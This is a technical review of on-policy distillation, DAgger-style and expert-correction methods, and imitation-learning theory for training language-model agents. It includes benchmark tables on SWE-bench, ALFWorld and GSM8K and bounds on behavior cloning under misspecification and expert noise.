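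In the problem about six boxes of 17 pens, the student writes that 17 × 6 = 92. The copy that has the worked solution in its prompt gives "92" a low probability and "102" a high one. If "92" is already in the prefix, the solution should also make the copy more likely to correct it. The student learns to match the copy's predictions without seeing the solution. This gives a training signal even when every attempt at a problem fails, a case in which GRPO gives none. Strauss and colleagues list several papers from 2026 that use OPD for self-improvement from various kinds of feedback.

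The extra information also changes predictions in ways unrelated to correctness. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a blog post, notes that some of the tokens where predictions differ most may reflect only style. A copy that has seen the solution may also favor skipping steps the student still needs. A program that checks the final answer gives far less information but has less of this bias.

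On-policy distillation is sometimes used to change a model's style. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) used self-distillation to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reason more briefly without losing performance, and the training used no reward for correct answers.

Smaller models can also help to teach a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds a stand-in teacher from a frozen 8-billion-parameter model and two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, from before and after reinforcement learning. Comparing the two small versions shows what reinforcement learning changed, and running it at that size takes less compute. Using three models instead of one made each training step only 20% slower, because most of the time is spent generating the student's answers.

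## Does DAgger help agents that act over many turns?

An agent is a language model that works in turns. In each turn it writes reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a command that edits a file. A program carries out the action and returns an observation, such as the search results or an error message. The prefix for the next turn is the whole history, including observations that neither the student nor the teacher wrote.

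### A mistake changes what the agent sees next

A wrong line in a single answer changes only the text, but an agent's wrong action can also change its environment. Suppose a program has a bug in one file and the agent edits another. The next test run reports new errors, and the agent must then work with a damaged program that appears in no demonstration. This problem motivates *SAGE-OPD* (2026), a method for deciding at each turn how far to trust the teacher. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agent tasks with long reasoning, where the text grows but the problem being solved stays the same.

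Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far two student models' histories diverge from the expert's. They generated 50 attempts per model on ten software bugs, turned the history at each turn into a vector, and compared the distributions of student and expert vectors. Although both students had trained on the expert's runs, their distance from the expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Different samples of the expert's runs stayed close to each other. This confirms the mismatch, but the distance between histories does not measure how much worse the student acts because of it.

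The effect on training is less consistent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues applied ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD) to ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The gap between teacher and student widened with every turn, and the success rate of students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters collapsed to almost zero. Across ALFWorld, a simulated shop and a simulated science laboratory, their 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 0.17%. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also used OPD and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to train a student of the same size on the same three benchmarks, but their student averaged 16.1%. The collapse must therefore depend on details of the set-up as well as the number of turns.

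### Taking turns with the teacher

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to agents that repair software. As in the original, the teacher and student each take some of the steps, chosen at random, and the teacher labels every state, but each step is now a whole turn of reasoning and action. In each of five rounds, the agent makes one run on each of 512 tasks, and the program discards runs that end without a valid submission. The student then trains on the teacher's text for every turn of the remaining runs, including turns the student took.

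The labels consist only of text, so the method also works with commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities, which OPD requires.

The method differs from the original algorithm in two ways. The student makes three passes over each new batch instead of retraining on everything collected so far, and the teacher still takes some of the turns in every round. The teacher's share $\beta_i$ is 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the last three, whereas the guarantee for DAgger requires the average share to approach zero. In the last three rounds, about 99% of histories that reach turn 10 contain at least one student turn, since $0.6^9 \approx 0.01$. But the chance that the student takes five given turns in a row is only $0.4^5$, or about 1%. The student therefore gets very little practice recovering from a long series of mistakes, though it gets plenty after isolated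 ones.

A variant uses the rollouts of AggreVaTe. The student acts for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher finishes the task. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's turns, whereas the original AggreVaTe trained it on the cost of each action.

The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialized in code. Li, Qiang and colleagues trained the students on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with tests that check the repair, and held back 100. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from other projects. The researchers used 466 because the rest would not run on their system.

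| Training | 4B, held-out tasks | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held-out tasks | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

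DAgger solved about 18 more SWE-bench tasks than OPD at the smaller model size and 17 more at the larger. If the runs were independent, the standard error of each difference would be nearly three percentage points, so neither lead is conclusive by itself. But the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The reinforcement learning result is weak evidence because that model trained on only 293 tasks.

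OPD and DAgger differ both in who acts and in what the student learns from. OPD scores the student's own tokens, whereas DAgger provides complete teacher turns, which can contain actions the student would never have tried. SFT uses the same kind of label as DAgger, so comparing those two better shows the effect of training on the student's own states. DAgger beat SFT by 4.4 points at 4B and 6.4 at 8B. However, their data also differed, since SFT kept only the 684 teacher runs that passed all tests, while DAgger started from 2,560 runs and kept any with a valid submission.

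The paper also compares the methods at 4B with equal numbers of what it calls effective samples, using 100 of the SWE-bench tasks. After 3,000 samples, DAgger solved 20% and OPD 13%. With more data, DAgger reached 26%, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. An early student acting alone often fails before it reaches anything worth learning, which may explain OPD's slow start.

### Is the student closer to the teacher on its own states?

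Li, Qiang and colleagues also let the 4B students act alone on 100 SWE-Gym tasks and measured the per-token reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. With SFT, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 later in training. With either form of mixed rollout, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there, ending roughly 20% below SFT. With OPD, it was still near 0.126 after 3,000 samples, although OPD's training objective is to reduce this divergence.

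They read the rebound under SFT as a sign that expert runs don't cover the student's states. That is plausible, but the definition of exposure bias compares two averages, and they report only the distance on the student's histories, not the distance on the teacher's. If the SFT student had begun to overfit its 684 runs, its predictions could have become worse on new histories from both the student and the teacher.

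In an analysis of failed runs with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, only some of the results rest on enough runs to be useful. Among runs that submitted a repair but failed, 20.3% of the SFT student's and 15.9% of the DAgger student's had syntax or runtime errors, each out of more than 300 runs. Only about seven OPD runs and ten DAgger runs ended without a submission. Repetitive loops occurred in 44.3% of those OPD runs and 22.7% of those DAgger runs, or roughly three runs and two runs.

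These results are all for small students that still fail at least 70% of the tasks and have a stronger model to correct them. A frontier agent makes fewer and probably different mistakes, and its developer may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. The experiment is evidence that DAgger can transfer skill to a small agent, but it gives little reason to expect the same gain for a frontier agent.

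Another drawback is that the teacher writes a full turn at every state, even when the student acts. *When and What to Teach* (2026) lists older variants of DAgger that query the expert less often. SafeDAgger queries the expert only when it predicts that the student will deviate, ThriftyDAgger keeps the number of queries within a budget, and in HG-DAgger a person decides when to step in.

### Letting the expert finish

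Lauffer and colleagues had already tried a simpler scheme in December 2025. The student starts a software task, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and completes it. The expert is not told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, fixed it and tested the fix.

These runs are called on-policy expert corrections. A correction goes into the training data only if the final repair passes the tests, and the loss covers only the expert's turns. Being able to test the final result is an advantage over labeling one turn at a time, because a labeled action that is never carried out has no result to check. However, the method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, and the stored openings become less typical of the student as it learns.

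The larger student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, had already trained on 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are its scores on SWE-bench Verified after further training:

| Additional training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
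| … with the loss also on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| … without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The mixture of 961 and 961, a total of 1,922 examples, beat 3,000 complete expert runs. The 40.0% model trained on nearly 5,000 examples, about a fifth of them corrections, so an existing model trained on about 5,000 expert runs is a good comparison. Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% for the existing model, but its developers had reported 40.2%, so the size of the advantage depends on the evaluation.

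Adding the student's turns to the loss removed almost all of the gain, even though they came from runs that ended in a correct repair. Training on runs written wholly by the student, with the same checks, made the 32B model much worse and hardly changed a 7B model. The student's histories were useful as prefixes but harmful as examples to imitate, which fits the logic of DAgger.

Filtering for runs that passed the tests also kept some in which the agent read the same file over and over, and training on these runs reinforced the habit. Only 3.6% of the runs in the 32B experiment had this fault, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points.

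A mixture of corrections and complete expert runs worked better than either alone. When the expert took over seemed to matter little. With equal amounts of data, students scored 31.0% when the expert took over in turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30, a difference of eight tasks out of 500 between the lowest and highest scores.

### How quickly should the teacher withdraw?

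Li, Zheng and colleagues also alternate between teacher and student at random, but compare probabilities instead of copying the teacher's text. On the student's turns the loss is reverse KL, and on the teacher's turns it is forward KL. The teacher's share falls to zero over the first 80% of training, along the curve

$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\pi\xi)\big)$$

where $\xi$ rises from 0 to 1. The share therefore changes slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. They tried other schedules with the 1.7-billion-parameter student, whose average success rates on the three simulated environments were:

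| Teacher's share of the turns | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary OPD) | 16.1% |
| 25% throughout | 16.1% |
| 50% throughout | 15.6% |
| 75% throughout | 14.8% |
| 100% to 0%, cosine | 19.9% |
| 100% to 0%, linear | 17.0% |
| 100% to 0%, exponential | 15.8% |

A permanent teacher did not help at all. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the student then never practices alone for long enough to learn how to recover. This makes it surprising that the software agents did so well with a teacher who kept 60% of the turns. One difference is that their teacher also labeled each of the student's turns.

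But the benefit may depend on the cosine shape. A linear schedule loses most of the gain, and the exponential schedule does slightly worse than using no teacher. The cosine schedule did help at all three student sizes tested, raising the success rate by about four points each time.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues limit the length of the student's rollout instead of having the teacher step into it. In one version, the student starts with one turn per task and gets another after every few training steps. In a second version, the teacher plays the opening of a successful run and the student finishes it, taking over earlier as training goes on. The 1.7-billion-parameter student, which had collapsed under ordinary OPD, reached about 18% or 19% with either version. Ordinary OPD had already worked for a 4-billion-parameter student, and the best setting raised its average only from 27.6% to 29.5%.

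### Replaying the teacher's histories

ReOPD (replayed-prefix on-policy distillation) goes further and removes the student's turns from the history. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, cut off a recorded teacher run at some turn. The student writes the next turn, and the teacher scores every token of it. The student's action is never executed, so training needs no search engine, code interpreter or other live environment. The tokens within the current turn are on-policy, but the earlier turns are off-policy because they come from the teacher.

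They justify this with a bound on how far the training loss can be from the loss one would like to reduce. Let $d_S^t$ be the distribution of histories that the student reaches by turn $t$, and $\rho_t$ the distribution of histories used in training. The desired loss $R^*$ compares the student with an ideal target on $d_S^t$. The actual loss $L$ compares it with the teacher on $\rho_t$. If the loss against the ideal target never exceeds $B$, then for each task

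$$|R^* - L| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_S^t,\rho_t) + \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}[\epsilon_t(h)]\Big)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, and $\epsilon_t(h)$ is the error from using the teacher in place of the ideal target after history $h$. The proof first moves from the student's histories to the training histories while keeping the ideal target fixed, which contributes at most the first term. It then replaces the ideal target with the teacher while keeping the histories fixed, which contributes at most the second term.

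With fully on-policy histories, the first term is zero, but the teacher may give poor guidance in states it would never have reached itself. Replayed histories avoid this problem because they stay in states familiar to the teacher, but the student will not encounter those histories in use. The best training distribution may therefore lie between the two.

The bound shows this trade-off but doesn't resolve it. We can't measure $\epsilon_t$ because nobody knows the ideal target. Distributions over long histories also overlap very little, so the total variation is probably close to its maximum of 1 after a few turns of free text. The first term is then about $2B$, its maximum, and we can no longer use the bound to judge which histories are better.

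Liao and colleagues therefore rely on a practical rule. They compare how likely the student and the teacher were to take the recorded actions $a_s$:

$$\hat r_t = \prod_{s<t}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_s \mid h_s)}{\pi_T(a_s \mid h_s)}$$

If the student gives each action 60% of the probability the teacher gives it, this ratio is 0.13 after four turns. The ratio shrinks fairly regularly from turn to turn, so they replace it with a simple schedule that samples turn $t$ in proportion to $\kappa^t$, with $\kappa = 0.6$. In long runs, the first turn gets 40% of the training, the second 24% and the third 14%. All turns after the fifth together get less than 8%.

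### Does more on-policy training always help?

The main tests used mathematics problems with a Python tool and factual questions with a search tool. The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks and the search figures over seven.

| Task | Teacher | Student | OPD | ReOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B | 4B | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Mathematics | 8B | 4B | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Mathematics | 30B | 4B | 51.1% | 52.5% |
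| Mathematics | 30B | 8B | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Search | 4B | 4B | 40.6% | 40.5% |
| Search | 8B | 4B | 39.1% | 39.0% |

ReOPD did better in mathematics and about equally well in search, even though its histories were less on-policy in every case. The two methods also tied when one student learned both tasks together. Each ReOPD rollout took at most a quarter as long as the other method's. The teacher's recordings were already available from its earlier reinforcement learning. When Liao and colleagues counted the time to make new ones, ReOPD was still more than twice as fast.

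These results are evidence against the view that more on-policy training is always better, but they don't show that on-policy text is unimportant. SFT on the same teacher runs reached 46.1% with the 4B teacher, 11 points below ReOPD. Both methods use the teacher's histories, but in ReOPD the student writes the current turn and the teacher scores it. The first turn has no earlier actions to replay, so 40% of the training in long runs is fully on-policy anyway.

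An unreliable teacher is a less certain explanation for OPD's deficit. Liao and colleagues expect the largest gains where teacher and student differ most, but the gain for the 4B student was 2.1 points with the 4B teacher, 2.7 with the 8B and only 1.4 with the 30B. The ties in search may reflect short histories, since the search agent could use its tool at most four times, compared with 16 for the mathematics agent.

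Another experiment kept the 8B teacher as the judge but took the histories from other models. The student did best with the teacher's own histories and worse with those of larger or stronger models. Liao and colleagues conclude that a teacher's guidance is good only on the kind of history it would generate itself. But a stronger model's histories may also be further from the student's, which would increase the other term of the bound.

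Training mainly on early turns helped too, as training on the opening tokens had for single answers, and the reason is just as uncertain.

A bad action does limited harm in either task, because a failed search or calculation usually doesn't affect the next one. In software repair, a bad edit stays in the file until someone fixes it, and a student trained only on replayed histories never has to work with a file it broke itself. ReOPD has no results on software repair, where DAgger and expert corrections did well.

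*Branching On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead added more of the student's own text. Its method, BranchOPD, picks up to three points in a student's run where the student was uncertain or the teacher disagreed. The student writes two new continuations from each point, and the teacher scores them all. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate by 13.8 points over ordinary OPD.

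Part of that gain may come from an extra loss that discourages formatting errors and text after the final answer. In single-answer mathematics, where Chen, Liu and colleagues gave every method this extra loss, the separate contributions are clearer:

| Student's text in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 38.9% |
| Seven independent answers per problem | 39.1% |
| One answer and up to six branches | 44.4% |

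Using seven times as many on-policy answers made almost no difference, while the branches added more than five points. On this evidence, the choice of prefixes matters more than the amount of on-policy text. Branching an agent's run also requires restoring the environment to its exact state at the branch point. This is possible in a text game, which can reload a saved state or replay the earlier actions, but not after an agent has sent an email, which it cannot take back.

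## In theory, when is imitating an expert's text enough?

For years, the main theoretical argument for training a student on its own states was a 2010 bound, under which the total error of behavior cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. In 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proved that this growth is avoidable. Under certain assumptions, a student can learn a long task from stored expert rollouts alone, and no method that queries the expert on the student's own states can guarantee a better rate in general. Papers from 2025 and 2026 then dropped these assumptions and found several ways stored text can be insufficient.

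### A guarantee without the horizon

The student receives $n$ complete rollouts by the expert $\pi^*$. From a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, it picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest total logarithmic loss on those rollouts, which for text is teacher forcing. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy, and $R$ the largest total reward that a rollout can earn. The theorem assumes that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same state, and that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

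$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates, and the number of steps $H$ does not appear. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, about 14,000 expert rollouts guarantee a loss of at most 1% of $R$, whether each rollout has 10 steps or 10,000.

The theorem shows how the loss depends on length, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much data a large model needs. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and the bound gives no guarantee until $n$ reaches about 90 billion rollouts. Finer measures of the size of $\Pi$ give tighter bounds for simple models.

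### Why the errors do not multiply

The proof counts whole rollouts instead of single steps. In the simplest case, all the candidates are deterministic. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the expert somewhere in at least 1% of the expert's rollouts. It fits $n$ rollouts perfectly with probability at most $0.99^n$. After 1,700 rollouts, the chance that any of a million such candidates still fits is below 5%. The expert's own policy always fits, so the student almost certainly ends up with a policy that agrees with the expert from start to finish in more than 99% of rollouts.

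This agreement also holds on the student's own rollouts. Until their first disagreement, student and expert take the same actions and reach the same states, so a rollout without any disagreement is equally likely whichever of them acts. In the remaining 1% of rollouts the student loses at most $R$, so its expected loss is at most $0.01R$.

For candidates that choose at random, the proof uses the fact that behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, like teacher forcing on text, is maximum likelihood over whole rollouts $o$. A standard result then bounds the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common:

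$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) = \sum_o \left(\sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}(o)} - \sqrt{P^{\pi^*}(o)}\right)^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

If the expert is deterministic, the chance of any disagreement during a rollout is at most four times this distance. Multiplying by $R$ gives the theorem, up to a small adjustment inside the logarithm.

### How the older bound fits in

The quadratic bound $T^2\epsilon$ remains true, but it takes the error rate per step, $\epsilon$, as given. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth a reward of up to 1, and the student disagrees with the expert in 1% of rollouts. By the argument above, the student loses at most 1 on average. If each of those rollouts contains a single wrong step, then $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $T^2\epsilon$ is also 1. If all 100 steps of those rollouts are wrong, then $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, although the student still loses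 at most 1. The older analysis combined two incompatible worst cases, because it allowed for errors concentrated in a few rollouts when estimating $\epsilon$ and for errors spread over many rollouts when converting $\epsilon$ into lost reward.

Quadratic growth returns if the student has separate parameters for every step, because there is then $H$ times as much to learn. With $\Pi_h$ as the set of candidates for a single step, the loss has these orders of magnitude:

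| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 for the whole rollout | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |
| At most 1 per step | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log\lvert\Pi_h\rvert/n$ |

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so the middle column applies to it. If a program marks only the final answer as right or wrong, the top row applies too.

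*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also proves a lower bound for the case where each step is worth one point. Even in a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where the expert can recover from any mistake with the loss of one point, every method loses at least on the order of $H/n$, including methods such as DAgger that query the expert.

Querying the expert can still help on particular tasks. In one example, the expert's first action is random and follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can make up for a wrong first one. A student trained only on stored rollouts has to learn the complicated rule, because the rollouts never show how to recover from a wrong first action. DAgger can skip the rule and learn the second action. The task has only two steps, so the advantage does not come from length.

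### Where length can still enter

The paper tested the theorem by training students with the same architecture as the expert but fresh random parameters, which guarantees that the student can represent the expert. It scaled the rewards so that the expert earned about 1 at every horizon. For a simulated walking figure, the student's loss barely changed as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, the loss fell slightly as the horizon rose.

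By contrast, loss rose with length in the one test that resembles language modeling, where a small GPT-2-style transformer had to close a sequence of open brackets of three kinds in the right order. The paper attributes this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex expert, and shows that the expert's weights grew with length. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on a rough measure of complexity. It also means that $\log|\Pi|$ may increase with length in the kind of task that matters for text.

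Imperfect training can also make the guarantee depend on length. If the student's total loss per rollout exceeds the best possible by $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the guarantee worsens by about $R\,\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$. This term has no explicit factor of $H$, but $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is a sum over all the steps, so a small excess per token adds up over a long text.

The theorem also needs a change for experts that choose at random, as writers do. The loss is then of the order

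$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + R\log n\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. It is never more than $R^2$, so with a fixed $R$ there is still no factor for length. But the first term shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. If every step earns a reward, keeping the total loss fixed can require a number of rollouts that grows with $H^2$. Querying the expert doesn't remove this requirement in the worst case.

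### When the student cannot represent the expert

The assumption that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy is called realizability, and its failure is called misspecification. A small student that learns from a large teacher is an obvious case. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, asked how much worse than the best available student the trained one can be. They look for guarantees of the form

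$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^*}) + \text{(an error that vanishes as } n \text{ grows)}$$

For next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to the length, and it can be infinite if a candidate gives probability zero to something the expert writes.

The student with the lower loss can be the wrong choice. Suppose an expert has one fixed 1,000-token answer for each of 1,000 prompts, and we must choose between two students that copy it imperfectly. Student A copies the expert exactly on 999 prompts, but on the last prompt it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of only 0.01. Student B gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of 0.998 on every prompt.

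| | Writes the expert's whole answer | Average loss per answer | Squared Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 99.9% of the time | 4.6 | 0.002 |
| Student B | 13.5% of the time | 2.0 | 1.27 |

Teacher forcing favors B, because a single answer with 1,000 very unlikely tokens outweighs 999 perfect ones. More data would not help, since these averages are already exact. B's distance from the expert is about 630 times A's. Rohatgi and colleagues describe this kind of growth with length.

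The stored answers do contain enough information to choose A. The $\rho$-estimator, a method from statistics, compares candidates in pairs on whole texts, and no single text can count for more than 1. In the example, each of the 999 answers counts about 0.46 in favor of A, and the last one counts at most 1 against it. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this method keeps $C$ constant at any length, using only stored expert rollouts. But it requires a search over all pairs of candidates, which isn't practical for a neural network. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ close to a constant, even for simple models that are linear in fixed features.

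They also proved that $C$ grows at least in proportion to length for every method that adds up a separate loss for each token. This includes Forward, an early relative of DAgger that trains on the student's own states. However, in the example behind this result, the best student's squared distance from the expert is $2^{-H}$, or about one in a million at 20 steps, so even 20 times that distance would do no harm. The example also gives the student separate parameters at every step. For the logarithmic loss itself, they give examples where the harm is large.

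### Does querying the expert fix misspecification?

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested language models with and without realizability. They first trained a base model by reinforcement learning and used the result as the expert. The student was a fresh copy of the base model, so it could certainly represent the expert. They did this separately for Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with given integers, and for two collections of mathematics problems. On all three tasks, SFT on the expert's answers matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster than SFT.

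They then changed the source of the answers, using ready-made correct solutions for Countdown and a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. SFT now fell well short of the expert. This fits their view that misspecification, not the accumulation of errors, explains why on-policy distillation often does better. But the experiment changed more than realizability. The earlier expert, made by reinforcement learning, had started from the same parameters as the student, so its answers were probably close to what the student already wrote, and SFT might have succeeded for that reason alone.

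To separate misspecification from length, their theory treats a whole answer as one action, so there is only one step and no error can lead to another. Let $\pi^*_\Pi$ be the best student in $\Pi$ and $\pi^e$ the expert, and define

$$C^e = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\Pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^e(y\mid x)}$$

over all prompts $x$ and answers $y$. They construct a task where any method that sees only $n$ stored answers loses at least on the order of $C^e\log|\Pi|/n$, up to the maximum of 1. Imagine a teacher that solves a problem by a two-line argument 99.9% of the time and by a long elementary calculation otherwise. If the student can manage only the calculation, just one stored answer in a thousand is of any use to it, and $C^e$ is about 1,000. In on-policy distillation the student writes the calculation itself, and the teacher only has to score it.

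This result is compatible with the success of the $\rho$-estimator on stored text because the two use different standards. The guarantee of Rohatgi and colleagues is about how closely the student's distribution resembles the expert's. In the two-line example, even the best student writes almost nothing that the expert would write, so a guarantee relative to the best achievable distance rules out almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues judge the student only by whether its answer is right, and they argue that resemblance is often too strict a standard. On a mathematics competition, the model DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a smaller model distilled from it differed by 5.5 percentage points in accuracy, but by 29 points in how often their answers contained the word "wait".

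The teacher's scores must still move the student toward right answers, which isn't guaranteed. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an action is a point on a plane, and it earns a reward if its vertical coordinate is not negative. The expert's points scatter around $(-2, 2)$. One student can move its center only up and down. Minimizing reverse KL to the expert puts its center at $(0, 2)$, where it succeeds 97.7% of the time. Another student can move its center only along the diagonal through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Minimizing reverse KL puts its center at $(0,0)$, where it succeeds half the time, although it could reach nearly 100% by moving up the diagonal. It stays at $(0,0)$ because matching the expert's horizontal position, which doesn't affect the reward, pulls it down the diagonal as strongly as matching the vertical position pulls it up.

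Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, show that the student's own prefixes can also mislead. In their example there are two candidates. The bad one often visits a state in which the good one would do badly, but the good one almost never goes there. If training starts with rollouts by the bad candidate, the good one looks worse on those prefixes, so the bad one stays in charge and collects more of the same. DAgger and common forms of on-policy distillation can fail in this way. Their remedy gives a prefix $\xi$ that was written by the current student $\pi_t$ the weight

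$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P^{\pi}(\xi)}{P^{\pi_t}(\xi)}\right\}$$

when judging a candidate $\pi$. Errors after prefixes that $\pi$ would rarely write then count for little.

Liu and colleagues also compare student rollouts with teacher rollouts when the goal is low reverse KL. If the teacher's probabilities for every possible token are available, both kinds of rollout allow the same guarantee up to constant factors. If only the probability of the token actually written is available, as in the sampled version of on-policy distillation, student rollouts can require many more examples than teacher rollouts, because teacher rollouts show which tokens the teacher is likely to write and a student may never generate those tokens. These guarantees assume that the teacher gives enough probability to the text that candidate models write, and the constants may grow with length.

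### When the expert makes random mistakes

An expert can also be one that the student could copy, but that sometimes slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such an expert by

$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

With probability $\eta$, the action $a$ comes from a noise distribution $\nu$ instead of the clean expert $\pi^*$. The student sees only the noisy expert but should perform as well as the clean one.

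Stored rollouts are then a poor source for long tasks. At 1% noise, a rollout of 500 steps is free of slips with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 1 in 152. At 1,000 steps it is about 1 in 23,000. If everything after the first slip is useless for learning, the student needs that many times more rollouts. Sriraman and colleagues proved that this is the true price in the worst case, even if the student knows the noise rate and the noise distribution. For a deterministic expert, the squared distance from the clean expert is at most of the order

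$$(1-\eta)^{-H-2}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

and on the hardest tasks no method can avoid exponential growth with $H$. Filtering out the rollouts that fail a final check would not get around this, because if every slip is fatal the filter discards 151 of every 152.

If we instead query the expert on the student's states, the student chooses every action and the expert's answers serve only as labels. If the expert makes a mistake at step 50, that label is wrong, but the mistake does not enter the prefix for step 51. With 1% noise, 99% of the labels are right at every step, however long the rollout.

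Their algorithm, NAIL, gives each candidate policy a weight. In each round it acts with the weighted mixture of all candidates, asks the noisy expert for a label at every state, and raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the labels well. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean expert, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2}$$

rounds, which is polynomial in the length. Another version works without knowing the noise, and with no factor for length, if the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is spread over many actions. Neither version can run on a real network, because both keep a weight for every candidate.

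### Two tests with noisy teachers

In their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent but, as in the theory, had the student generate its prefixes greedily, always taking its most probable token. Standard on-policy distillation samples the prefixes instead.

The first task is to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running total. The noisy teacher replaces a digit with a random one 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total it writes only random digits. Since a random digit is sometimes right, about one in 340 of its solutions is free of errors. SFT learned nothing from more than a million of these solutions. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, with both forward and reverse KL, while both greedy versions of it reached perfect accuracy. With a clean teacher, SFT learned fastest, as the 2024 theorem would suggest.

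Training on the student's own prefixes was not enough here because the teacher was designed to answer at random after any wrong total in the prefix, including the student's. Once the student samples a wrong digit, the remaining labels are useless. DAgger doesn't help either when the teacher cannot recover from errors. Greedy writing works because it keeps the student's random slips out of the prefix. A real teacher can often continue sensibly after one wrong number, so the test exaggerates the failure of both SFT and standard distillation. With shorter sums and lower noise rates, noise sometimes helped SFT, possibly because it showed the student some unusual states.

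The second test used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model as the student. The student started at 9.1% accuracy.

| Teacher's sampling temperature | Teacher's accuracy | SFT | Standard on-policy distillation | Greedy versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | Well below the on-policy methods | Up to about 40% | Up to about 40% |
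| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Above 9.1% |

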